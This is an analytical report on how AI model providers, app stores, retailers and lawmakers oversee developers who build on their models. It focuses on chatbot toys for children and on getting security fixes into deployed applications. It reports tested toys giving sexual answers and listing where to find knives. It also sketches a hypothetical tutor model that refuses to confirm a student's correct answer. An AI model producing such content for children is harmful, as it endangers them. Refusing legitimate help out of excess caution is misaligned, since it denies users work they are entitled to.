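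Google is stricter with developers than OpenAI is. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* contrasts OpenAI's narrow prohibition with Google's rule against using the Gemini API in products for people under 18. PIRG still found at least five toys for sale online whose makers claimed to use Gemini.

R.J. Cross of PIRG, who worked on both the 2025 and 2026 tests, argues that it makes no sense for a company without a child-safe chatbot to let anyone with a credit card build a children's product on the same technology. OpenAI could reply that a developer can make a product much narrower than ChatGPT. A homework helper that refuses everything except algebra is plausibly safe for a twelve-year-old even if a general chatbot isn't. But the developer has to add those restrictions, and a provider that doesn't check has no basis for assuming they did.

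Mattel, the most prominent toy company to work with OpenAI, has been more cautious than its smaller rivals. It announced the partnership in 2025, and OpenAI said the first products would be for families and older customers, not for children under 13. Companies without Mattel's direct access to OpenAI or its money for thorough testing were already selling products for three-year-olds.

### Checks at sign-up

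In early 2026, PIRG tried to get developer access from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, using the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc." Landymore reports that the first four asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors.

The testers then built a chatbot imitating a teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes on each. An NBC News story, *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, identifies the three as Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so Anthropic's question did not prevent the testers from building a toy chatbot.

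The test shows how easily a toymaker can start work, but not how easily it can sell the result. A provider could reasonably let people experiment, since a prototype on a researcher's laptop harms nobody, and step in when a product begins to attract traffic. PIRG did not launch a toy to test whether the three companies would notice. The Kumma case suggests they might not have, since OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG published its findings.

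Asking about minors is cheap because it lets a provider concentrate on a few applicants. Suppose that a million people open developer accounts in a year and 1,000 of them plan to build something for children. If an employee spent ten minutes on every account, the work would take:

1,000,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 167,000 hours

That is more than 80 people working full time. If the provider asks everyone one question, and 800 of the 1,000 answer honestly, an employee can spend half an hour on each of the 800:

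800 × 0.5 hours = 400 hours

One person could do this in about ten weeks. The figures are invented, but the difference is so large that cost is a poor reason not to ask. Cross says that in the AI companies' place, she would at least want a list of everyone who had declared a plan to make a children's product.

The other 200 would be missed, including any who lied because they expected a review. So would a developer who signed up to summarize invoices and decided a year later to build a toy. A provider could catch some of these developers by asking again when an account's traffic grows sharply.

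Microsoft has long required customers to apply if they want to weaken or switch off abuse monitoring in its Azure OpenAI service, according to the Center for American Progress' *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024). The application form asked about the organization, its size and its industry, and listed seven narrow uses for which Microsoft might agree. Developers who keep the standard monitoring face no delay. This check wouldn't have helped with Kumma, however, if FoloToy never asked OpenAI to turn off a safeguard.

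### What a provider can see afterwards

OpenAI told PIRG that it runs classifiers to help stop people from using its services to harm minors. Such monitoring takes no developer time and covers everyone who uses the API, including those who lied at sign-up. It is also the only provider check based on what an application does rather than what its developer promises.

A toy is difficult to monitor because its conversations may contain no sign that a child is involved. An adult in a power cut might also ask, "Where are the matches?" Kumma discussed roleplay between a teacher and a student, which adults may also write about as fiction. If requests don't reveal the user's age, a classifier that blocked all such text would also block much legitimate use. If the sign-up form had asked about children, OpenAI could have applied stricter thresholds to the toymaker's account alone.

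Monitoring also fails when a provider can't connect traffic to a product. In December 2025, PIRG reported that a plastic bunny made by Alilo had given explicit answers. OpenAI then told Ars Technica that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's domain. It was still investigating whether Alilo was sending requests through its API. The toy could have reached an OpenAI model through another company's account, or Alilo could have been using a different model. Safety identifiers can distinguish users within an account, but they don't identify the toy each user has.

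Closer monitoring also creates a privacy risk for the children it protects. Murray and colleagues point out that recordings of a child's voice are highly sensitive, partly because criminals can use them to imitate the child. A provider that stored more conversations to find abusive toys would hold more of these recordings. It could reduce the risk by classifying the text as it passes and keeping only the flagged parts, but a human reviewer would then have less context for judging whether a flag was right.

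### Punishment after complaints

Suspension is a provider's strongest sanction, and it takes little work because the provider needs to investigate only the developers someone complains about. Relying on complaints also means that suspension usually comes after the harm. A three-year-old doesn't know that a toy's answer is wrong, and a parent may not be in the room to hear it. The complaint about the toy Kumma came from professional testers who had set out to find such answers.

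Another obstacle is that users' reports of bad answers may not reach the model provider. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, noted in 2024 that ChatGPT users could report a bad answer directly to OpenAI, while users of Snapchat's My AI, which ran on OpenAI's technology, reported it to Snapchat. OpenAI did not require Snapchat to pass the report on, and a developer who has broken the provider's rules has little reason to volunteer the evidence. OpenAI and Microsoft also had public feedback forms, but a user of another company's product would have had to know whose model it used and then search for the form. A parent would find it harder to report a bad answer from a talking bear than from Snapchat, because the bear has no screen.

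Whether the threat of suspension makes developers more careful depends on how likely they think it is and how much it would cost them. Suppose that a toymaker can save $20,000 by skipping safety work, and that losing access would cost it $200,000 in sales. Skipping the work pays if the chance of suspension is below:

20,000 / 200,000 = 10%

If the company can open a new account under another name and lose only $2,000, skipping the work saves money even if suspension is certain. Lax sign-up checks like those PIRG encountered therefore also weaken the threat of punishment. If an email address and a card are enough to open an account, a suspended developer can probably return with different ones. Providers could verify the company behind an account that serves children, as banks do with business customers, but honest developers would bear some of the cost.

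Suspension also affects customers who did nothing wrong. A family's $99 toy bear may stop talking, and a school may lose its AI tutor in the middle of term. A provider may therefore hesitate to suspend the developer of a popular product over a fault that the developer could fix after a warning.

### The tests a year later

Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes PIRG's tests of seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report. Two toys, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told the researchers where to find dangerous objects. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. The bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, had also failed the year before, when Alilo said it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review".

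Kumma did much better than in 2025, cutting off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Suspension and bad publicity may have pushed FoloToy to fix its bear. Alilo's bunny failed again, and OpenAI had no account in Alilo's name to suspend, which seems to support this explanation. But two toys are very weak evidence, and PIRG's results can't separate the effect of the suspension from the effects of FoloToy's far greater press attention, its temporary halt to its own sales, and a possible change of model.

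The safety filters in the panda and the bunny became less reliable as the conversations went on. Long conversations would be a problem even if they didn't. Suppose that a filter misses 1% of the bad replies that a model produces, and that over several afternoons the model produces 100 of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that the child hears at least one is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A company that tries ten dangerous questions once each would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any failure. This may be one way a toymaker can test its product, find nothing wrong and still sell an unsafe toy.

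In separate tests, Common Sense Media found that 27% of AI toys' outputs were inappropriate for children, including mentions of self-harm, drugs and risky behavior. That percentage depends heavily on what the testers asked, so the rate in ordinary play could be different. Still, the finding makes it harder to attribute PIRG's results to just two bad products.

Some of the faults had nothing to do with the model. The Curio Grok rocket and the Ropet robotic pet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The Ropet also photographed a researcher unexpectedly, even in "Minor Mode", which its maker claims prevents new photos. A model provider receives only what the toy sends it, so somebody would have to examine the toy itself to detect a camera that is on when it should be off.

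### What providers required in 2024

The Center for American Progress warned about the gap between chatbots and APIs well before the toy cases. In 2024, six months after recommending a set of changes, it reviewed the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta and found that none had made the changes.

The review prioritized four changes. Users of any application should be able to report problems to the model provider as well as to the developer. Filters should be on by default, and providers should require them. Providers should publish how many violations they find and how they respond. Finally, they should give developers complete and clear instructions for following the rules. At the time, the instructions were spread over help forums, reference pages and legal policies, and the review noted that quickstart guides left out responsible use and policy compliance.

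The review covered what the companies published, so it would have missed any unpublished enforcement, but it is still a useful baseline. Google has since moved in the opposite direction on filters, switching off its adjustable ones by default for newer models. PIRG's experience in 2026 suggests that four of its five providers still asked very little at sign-up.

The missing statistics make it hard to tell whether usage policies work. In 2024, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Anthropic published reports about their models' capabilities but not the number of policy violations they detected or that were reported to them. OpenAI had published some information, but only about campaigns to influence public opinion. Without the number of suspensions, neither developers nor regulators can estimate the 10% in the toymaker's calculation. Each year, a provider could publish how many account holders told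 it they served minors, how many of them it suspended, and how many of those it had found through monitoring before anyone complained.

### App stores and shops

Applications often reach users through an app store, whose owner can set its own rules. Google Play required generative AI apps on Android to let users report problems inside the app, according to the Center for American Progress in 2024. Since November 2025, Apple's app review guidelines have required apps to clearly disclose when they share personal data with another company's AI and to get explicit permission first. If the programmer published the homework helper as an iPhone app, students would have to agree before it sent their personal information to OpenAI.

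App store rules reach developers who have never looked for safety advice, because a rejected app can't be sold through the store until its developer complies. The rules work best for features that a reviewer can see on a screen, such as a report button. A reviewer who tries a tutoring app for a few minutes can't tell whether the score lookup checks the login or whether the filter keeps working through a long conversation.

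App store rules also leave large gaps. The Center for American Progress notes that the website version of an app may lack the reporting feature that the Android version must include. A homework helper that runs in a browser needs nobody's approval. Curio, which makes several AI toys, has an app that lets parents monitor conversations. A store could inspect that app, but this would be a poor way to find out what the toys tell children.

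Retailers can refuse to sell chatbot toys. On November 23, 2026, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling them for children under 16 until independent tests showed they were safe. The groups had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Amazon first answered that sellers must comply with the law. Within about ten days it had removed many of the toys, and it said that brands would need advance approval and would have to meet extra safety and privacy requirements (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). The products came from at least eight brands, including Alilo, GoLabs, Curio and Miko.

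Walmart and Macy's had made similar moves about two weeks earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026). Tangermann (2026) reports in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* that eBay had not followed by December 2.

OpenAI had been unable to find Alilo's traffic, but Amazon could act without knowing which model a toy used or whose account paid for it. A few large shops can also affect dozens of toymakers at once. But a shop that removes whole categories of product treats careful and careless companies alike, and a toymaker can still sell through its own website. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, the children's advocacy group that helped organize the letter, told Giella that Amazon had missed a few toys and that it was unclear how it would decide which brands to approve. If Amazon relies on what brands say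 about their own toys, its approval, like a sign-up form, will depend on companies answering truthfully.

### What European law makes providers tell developers

The European Union's AI Act gives some of the exchange between model providers and application developers a legal basis. Article 53 obliges the provider of a general-purpose model to write documentation for companies that plan to build the model into their own systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include:

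- the tasks the model is for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy
- the release date, the license and the ways in which the provider distributes the model
- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the instructions, tools and infrastructure that a developer needs in order to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected it, where applicable

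The list in Annex XII would fill some of the gaps that Liang and colleagues found in model cards. It would help the programmer of the homework helper much less, because details such as the number of parameters don't help keep one student from seeing another's scores. The list doesn't mention default filter settings, common mistakes in connecting tools, or examples of safe code, although a provider could include them under limitations or instructions. The duty to keep documentation current may be more valuable. Developers would benefit if it led providers to explain clearly when a change of model also turns a filter off.

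The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until a year later, so as of December 2026 it has had that power for only four months. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models released before August 2, 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply. Free, open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

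Article 53 requires providers to inform their customers, so it addresses the first of the four steps from a practice to a running application. A provider can comply fully even if most of its customers never open the document. The Act also puts some duties on developers themselves. Article 50, for example, requires companies that provide conversational AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That exception is difficult to apply to a talking toy bear when a three-year-old believes the bear is alive.

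### California's chatbot and toy laws

California puts more of the burden directly on whoever offers the product. In 2025 it passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, and on September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more, SB 1119 and SB 867.

| Law | Who has to comply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (2025) | Operators of companion chatbots | A procedure for dealing with suicidal users; for minors, a notice that the chatbot is AI, reminders to take a break, and no sexually explicit material |
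| SB 1119 (2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | Time limits for minors, alerts to parents about threats of self-harm, risk assessments and independent audits |
| SB 867 (2026) | Toymakers, sellers and shops | No toys with companion chatbots until January 1, 2031 |

Under SB 243, an operator is whoever makes a companion chatbot available to people in California. OpenAI is the operator of ChatGPT, but the operator of an application built on OpenAI's API would normally be its developer. The law therefore reaches developers who have no contact with the model provider, if they know about it.

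The number of developers affected depends on the definition of a companion chatbot, which covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A text-only algebra tutor that gives hints probably falls outside this definition, but a tutor with a name and a personality that remembers a student's birthday and asks about her weekend might fall within it. A programmer could add those features in an afternoon to make the tutor friendlier, without realizing that they might bring new legal duties.

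The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) summarizes the duties that SB 243 already imposed. A developer can implement most of them with a few screens and a filter. SB 1119 demands more, including limits on minors' use and alerts to parents, which Lecher (2026) describes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must also assess the likelihood of harm to users and submit to an independent audit. The audit reports stay confidential, but from 2028 the attorney general will publish an annual report on them. Public prosecutors can enforce the law, and a child or parent can sue an operator for harm that a violation causes.

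OpenAI supported SB 1119, but it already had parental controls and a system for estimating users' ages in ChatGPT, so its support doesn't indicate what the law will cost small developers. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023*, the legislature's analysis of a closely related bill, records the American Innovators Network's objection that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The Children's Advocacy Institute objected that the same bill did too little to protect children.

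SB 867 takes the decision about safety away from developers. It bans making, selling or offering to shops toys that contain a companion chatbot, according to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026). *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes the bill as a four-year moratorium on such toys for children under 16, starting at the beginning of 2027. When Padilla introduced the bill, it covered only products that the manufacturer designed or intended for children 12 or under.

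The age limit is important because sellers can change a toy's age label more easily than the toy itself. Many of the Amazon listings promoted toys for three-year-olds but gave the age range as 16 to 18 in their settings. A court would presumably consider the advertising and the product as well as the age the seller entered, but only if someone brought a case. In its fiscal analysis, *SB 867* (2026), the Senate Committee on Appropriations expected civil lawsuits in which plaintiffs could seek damages, legal costs and an order to stop.

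Suing a small toymaker in another country is slow and may recover nothing. A retailer with stores or warehouses in California is much easier to sue, which may be why the ban influenced retailers before it took effect. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that Amazon will not sell the toys in California once the ban applies.

The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that the law is too broad and would deny children technology that could benefit them. Kumma's improvement gives this argument some support, since the ban treats a toy bear that ends inappropriate conversations the same as a toy panda that lists hiding places for knives. Supporters can answer that one good result in one group's tests doesn't show that a toy is safe, and that there is no agreed test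 that would. A temporary ban leaves time to develop such a test, but it also removes most of the companies' reason to pay for one.

At the federal level, COPPA governs children's data but not what a toy may say to them. In March 2026, senators wrote to the Federal Trade Commission asking it to use its full authority against unfair or deceptive practices by AI toy companies, including educational claims made without evidence (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The commission could use that authority against a company that falsely advertises a toy as safe for children, but a company that promised less would be harder to pursue.

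### Whether to regulate developers directly

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines whether governments should place duties on downstream developers or only on model providers. It deals mainly with developers who modify a model, for example by training it further, and less with those who write a system prompt and code around it.

The case for regulating downstream developers directly begins with the fact that they can add dangerous abilities to a model or remove its safety features. Rules that apply only to the provider may then fail, because the provider tested a different model from the one in use. The main argument against direct regulation is that downstream developers are numerous, varied and multiplying, so a regulator would have trouble finding them, let alone inspecting them. The cost of compliance could also discourage useful products.

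They also consider less direct options. A government could require providers to reduce the risks of modification, perhaps by restricting which changes customers can make. It could also publish voluntary guidance or clarify when existing negligence law makes a developer liable. They recommend starting with guidance and expect rules for providers to be necessary. Direct regulation may be justified where developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. For comparison, they look at how governments deal with generic drugs, modified aircraft, chemicals and food.

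The toys raise a different problem from modified models because FoloToy could cause harm by putting OpenAI's model in front of small children, without making it more capable. Restricting what developers can change in a model would not prevent this, and the provider often can't see when it happens. Direct duties therefore seem easier to justify for risks that come from the setting than for those that come from the model, where the provider has more control.

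The objection about cost applies to both. Suppose that an independent audit costs $20,000. For an application with ten million users, that is a fifth of a cent each. For a homework helper with 400 students, it is:

20,000 / 400 = $50 per student

The programmer would probably shut the tutor down. Exempting small developers would prevent that, but it would also exempt small toymakers, whose customers need protection as much as anyone else's. California's laws limit the burden by covering particular uses instead of all applications. A law could also vary duties by company size, requiring every operator whose users are children to filter replies and provide a way to report problems, but requiring only the larger ones to pay for an audit. Small developers could meet the filtering requirement partly with free material such as OpenAI's teen safety policies.

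A government could instead require providers to ask every new customer whether minors will use its product, verify the companies that say yes, and pass on the safeguards that a children's product needs. This would put most of the cost on a few rich companies and would reach developers who have never heard of the law. Providers might respond by banning children's products from their APIs, which would end some useful ones. A ban would also do little without checks, since toymakers were already advertising Gemini toys despite Google's rule.

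## Getting fixes into applications already in use

An application that follows every rule on launch day can still be unsafe a year later, because attackers find new methods and providers correct advice that developers have already followed. If OpenAI corrected a mistake in its sample code for tools after the programmer of the homework helper had copied it, the homework helper would keep running the old code until the programmer replaced it.

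### Copies that never change

In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to copied code after someone corrects the original. They compared every version of 1.5 million Stack Overflow snippets with the code of 11,479 popular GitHub projects. They found copies in 2,824 projects, and 2,109 of these (75%) contained at least one snippet that had since changed on Stack Overflow. They also searched the projects' histories for developers who had switched to a newer version of a snippet and found none.

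Most of the missed changes were harmless, and only 43 of the 2,109 projects (2%) lacked a correction for a bug or a security flaw. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers relied on comments and edit notes to recognize corrections. Some developers may also have taken the code from another source and so had no reason to watch Stack Overflow. But other programmers had copied the 43 projects an average of 1,085 times each to develop their own versions, so one missed correction could affect many more programs.

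In 17 of the 29 cases with a dated warning, the developer copied the code an average of 1,060 days before anyone posted the warning. Few people reread a forum page three years after using it. In the other 12 cases, the warning had already been on the page for an average of 495 days. Developers of the search software Apache Lucene-Solr added a snippet in January 2012 that could let an attacker read confidential data. Stack Overflow users corrected it in March 2021, but the old version was still in the project when the researchers checked.

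Thirteen of the 43 projects missed the correction even though their code named the Stack Overflow post. Libraries have version numbers, which let automatic tools propose updates, and Jallow and colleagues want similar tools for snippets. Even with version numbers, Ma and colleagues found that many applications still used vulnerable libraries after a fixed version came out. A model provider could put a version number and a web address in each code example so that a coding agent could check for corrections.

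### Telling developers about the flaw

Jallow and colleagues also told the maintainers of all 43 projects what was wrong, mostly by writing to security mailing lists or the main contributor. The maintainers fixed the problem in 33 projects (77%), said three were no longer maintained, and didn't reply about the other seven. Most were evidently willing to fix the code once they knew about the flaw.

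*An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) reports much less success in getting fixes into existing projects. The researchers found 99 vulnerable C++ snippets on Stack Overflow that developers had reused on GitHub. Of the 287 GitHub files they checked that appeared to contain the flaws, 34 (12%) had a corrected version. They then used a script to post 174 reports on the projects' pages, each describing the flaw, a possible attack and a remedy.

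They received 15 replies. Nobody disputed the flaw, but only two developers said they had fixed it. Eight chose to keep the code because they thought attackers could never reach it. Some may have been right, since one flaw was in code used only to measure a program's speed. Other developers may have fixed the problem without replying, so two is a minimum.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show why one did so much better. Jallow and colleagues wrote to popular projects about flaws that already had a published correction. Verdi and colleagues included less popular projects, and many of their findings were poor coding practices that might never cause harm. Their reports also came from a script, which may have made them look like spam. The many small application developers are probably more like the developers Verdi and colleagues contacted. Many have no security mailing list, and some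 will have stopped working on the application.

### Emails to thousands of strangers

Experiments with control groups give a better estimate of how much a warning achieves, because some people fix a problem without being warned. In *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016), the researchers contacted thousands of organizations about industrial control systems that anyone could reach over the internet, gaps in firewalls, and servers that attackers could use to flood other computers with traffic. They wrote either to the network's listed contact for abuse reports or to a computer emergency response team, which was supposed to pass the warning on. They then scanned the machines for several weeks.

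Detailed emails sent directly to the network worked best. After two weeks, contacts who received one were about three times as likely as the control group to have fixed an exposed control system, and 2.4 times as likely to have fixed a firewall. The emails had no significant effect on the servers used for flooding attacks. Even with the best method, no more than 18% of contacts acted, about 11 percentage points above the control group. That figure overstates the response, because fixing a single machine counted as acting. The researchers wanted to warn all the firewall contacts before a related study came out, so they used the 25 days before the emails in place of a control group.

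Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, ran a similar experiment on websites. About 44,000 sites had known flaws in WordPress, a program for running websites, and updates were available to fix them. Another 925 had site-specific flaws that their owners probably didn't know about. The researchers randomly divided each set into five equal groups, emailed four of the groups in January 2016, and sent up to two reminders. The table shows the share of sites that were no longer vulnerable about a month later.

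| Who received the email | WordPress flaws | Site-specific flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | 23.3% | 2.2% |
| General addresses, such as info@ | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| The site's registered contact | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| The hosting company | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Security organizations, such as national response teams | 25.9% | 16.8% |

Almost a quarter of the WordPress sites in the control group became safe without a warning, mainly because owners regularly install new versions of WordPress. According to USENIX's *Errata Slip*, which corrects the paper's original figures, emailing the registered contact raised the number of fixed sites by 13.8% in relative terms, which the table shows is only about three percentage points.

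The site-specific flaws are more like a mistake in an application's own code, such as the homework helper's score lookup, because no general update removes them. About 13% of them disappeared after a warning, and almost none did without one. But each group had only 185 sites, and nine of the 93 fixes in the notified groups came from a single change by an outside supplier whose code all nine sites used. The owners of most of those nine sites may have done nothing.

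Many emails never reached anyone who could act on them. Nearly a fifth of the sites had no registered address, and the five largest hosting companies, which served about a quarter of the sites, did not react. When someone opened the report, the chance of a fix within five days was about 30% for WordPress and 25% for the site-specific flaws. After that, WordPress owners fixed their sites no faster than the control group. Stock and colleagues found that reminders led more people to read the report, but Li and colleagues found that repeating the message didn't lead to more fixes.

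Unlike these researchers, a model provider has an email address for every account, and its customers know who it is. But even if OpenAI emailed 1,000 developers about a mistake in their tools and all of them read the message, a response rate of 25% to 30% would mean that only 250 to 300 fixed it within a week. That estimate may be too high, because the website owners who opened a stranger's report were probably more conscientious than those who didn't. Researchers have since tried changing the sender, the format and the channel, but *Behind the Curtain* (Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2025) reports that fix rates remain consistently low.

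### A deadline from the app store

Google can do more than write to Android developers, because it controls the store where most of them publish. In its App Security Improvement program, Google combines a specific warning with a consequence:

1. Google scans each app before accepting it into Google Play and keeps scanning apps already in the store.
2. If it finds a known flaw, it alerts the developer by email and in the console where developers manage their apps. The alert links to a page about the flaw and usually gives a deadline.
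3. For some flaws, Google may refuse further updates to the app until the developer fixes the problem.
4. The developer uploads a new version and checks a few hours later whether the alert has gone.

Technology Decisions' *Google's ASI program has helped secure 275,000 apps* gave an early count of more than 90,000 developers who had improved their apps through the program. *Android Security Improvement update* (Mutchler and Kelly, 2019) reported that by February 2019 the program had helped more than 300,000 developers fix more than 1,000,000 apps. In 2018, over 30,000 developers fixed over 75,000 apps.

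These numbers are far larger than those the researchers' emails achieved, but they don't show how much the program increased the rate of fixing. Google gives the number of apps fixed but not the number it flagged, so the million could be 95% of the flagged apps or 30%. There was also no control group, and some developers would have updated a faulty library anyway, as many WordPress owners did.

A trial with home internet customers suggests how much adding a consequence to a notice can help. The customers had devices infected with Mirai, a program that takes over equipment such as cameras. When the internet provider restricted their connection and told them why, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, while email alone did no better than no message. But between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared without any notice, so the restriction's effect was much smaller than the 92% alone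 would suggest.

Google lists 26 warning campaigns with a deadline and 12 without one. For example, a campaign about trust managers began in February 2016 with a deadline, while one about unsafe encryption modes, which presumably include ECB, began in October 2020 without one. Google could estimate the effect of deadlines by using its own records to compare the share of flagged apps fixed in each campaign. This could overstate the effect, because Google may set deadlines for the more serious flaws, which developers might fix sooner anyway. Setting deadlines at random for similar flaws would be a better test.

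The threat of blocked updates also puts little pressure on a developer who doesn't plan any, so an abandoned app can remain in use with its flaw unfixed. Google can at least inspect the app itself, whereas a model provider sees only the requests that an application sends.

### Changing the model instead of the application

The provider of a hosted model can fix some problems in an application without the developer's help. If OpenAI improves a classifier that checks requests for severe misuse, the new version can protect every application that sends requests through it. The programmer of the homework helper doesn't have to read an email or change any code. The nine websites became safe in the same way when their supplier corrected its code.

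Whether a new model reaches an application depends on the model name in the application's requests. A name such as "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" refers to one dated version, called a snapshot. A shorter name such as "gpt-5-mini" is an alias, which the provider can redirect to another version. Using a dated name is called "pinning" the model, and developers have good reasons to do it. For example, a teacher who has spent a week checking the homework helper's hints would not want them to change the night before an exam.

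The provider can still change the filters around a pinned model, but the model itself stays the same until the provider retires it. On June 11, 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would remove six snapshots from its API on December 11, including the first versions of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters* explains that requests naming one of these snapshots will work until the removal and return an error afterward.

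These snapshots will have lasted about 16 months, judging by the August 2025 dates in their names. If researchers had found a serious weakness in one of them on the day of the notice, a developer with a pinned application could have kept using it for another six months, unless OpenAI had stepped in sooner. Other notice periods are shorter. Developers who used GPT-4o through the name "chatgpt-4o-latest" had about three months to move, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. A long notice period gives developers time to test the replacement, but it also keeps a faulty model in use longer.

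Retirement affects even developers who ignore every email. It also affects those who have abandoned their applications, whom Google can't reach by blocking updates. But it stops the old application without repairing it. If the programmer of the homework helper pinned GPT-5 mini and misses the notice, the students will have no tutor on December 11.

Providers don't always retire models for safety reasons. OpenAI said it was retiring a group of older models "to improve reliability and simplify model selection", according to an email that a developer posted on its forum as *Deprecation notice*. Anthropic says it retires older models as "safer and more capable" ones launch. A replacement may well be safer overall, but developers can't assume it is safer for their particular use.

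Even attentive developers can find the notices confusing. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on the same forum, a developer asked whether the alias "gpt-5-mini" would still work after the dated version was removed, which model it would then point to, and whether switching to it was safe. Another participant thought the notice was clear on this point. A developer who switches to the alias will receive later changes automatically, perhaps without noticing them.

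The notice may also have to pass through another company. Make, for example, lets customers use Claude models in automated office tasks. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told customers that their automations would fail unless they selected a replacement themselves. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service has its own retirement calendar, so a developer could read a notice that covers their model but applies to a different service.

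### What the provider can't change from its own servers

A provider can directly change only what it runs. The table applies this to faults that the homework helper might have.

| Fault | What the provider can do alone | What the programmer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives dangerous instructions | Change the model behind an alias, or block the replies | Replace a pinned model before it retires |
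| The provider's content filter misses a kind of abuse | Improve the filter | Switch the filter on, if it is optional |
| The hints-only rule doesn't work well with a new model | Very little | Rewrite the system prompt and test it |
| The school runs a downloaded model with a known weakness | Publish a better version | Install it |
| The score lookup trusts a number that the student typed | Warn the programmer, if the request reveals the mistake | Correct the code |

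Downloaded models are the hardest for a provider to fix. OpenAI publishes the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of some models, and anyone can run a copy on their own server. Running its own copy protects a school from sudden model retirements and lets it keep students' messages in the building. But OpenAI can't replace the copy or switch it off, and may not know that the school has one. Corrections to the original don't automatically reach the school's copy, just as they don't reach a snippet copied from Stack Overflow, and it may be harder to tell what a correction to a model would change.

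A system prompt written for one model can cause trouble when the provider replaces that model. Suppose a tutoring application's old model sometimes gave away answers, so the developer added "never reveal the solution under any circumstances" to the prompt and repeated it three times. A new model that follows instructions more strictly might refuse to tell a student that her own answer is correct. Another model might need different instructions to resist a student who claims to be a teacher. The provider can't find these problems by testing the model alone, because they come from the combination of the model and the prompt.

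Anthropic advises developers to test their applications thoroughly with the replacement model well before the retirement date. The programmer could save 50 real student questions, remove the names, and compare the two models' answers. This would take an afternoon, but it requires someone who is still looking after the tutor. The test should also cover the safety settings, since a new model can have different defaults. Google, for example, turned its adjustable filters off by default for newer Gemini models.

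Switching to a new model does not change the application's own code. If the score lookup accepts a student number from the chat, it will still do so after the programmer replaces the old model's name with the new one. A better model may be harder to trick into requesting a classmate's scores, but if it does request them, the code will still return them.

A provider could borrow part of Google's method for mistakes like this. OpenAI could warn developers whose tool descriptions let the model fill in a student number, but a deadline would be harder to justify. Letting the model fill in the number might be legitimate in a tool for teachers, who need to look up many students, and the application might check permissions in code that OpenAI can't see. Blocking those applications would punish developers who had done nothing wrong. A secret access key published inside an app is a clearer case, and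 the provider can cancel the key, although the app will then stop working until its developer installs a new one.

The best time for such a warning may be when OpenAI retires a model, because every developer who wants to keep an application pinned to that model running has to change at least one line of code. OpenAI could add the results of its check to the retirement email and include corrected examples in the migration guide. Many developers will probably give the job to a coding agent, so the guide could also include an instruction for the agent to check where each tool gets the user's identity. OpenAI could test this by including the warning in a random half of the emails and counting how many applications in each group still declare the same tool after the old model is gone.
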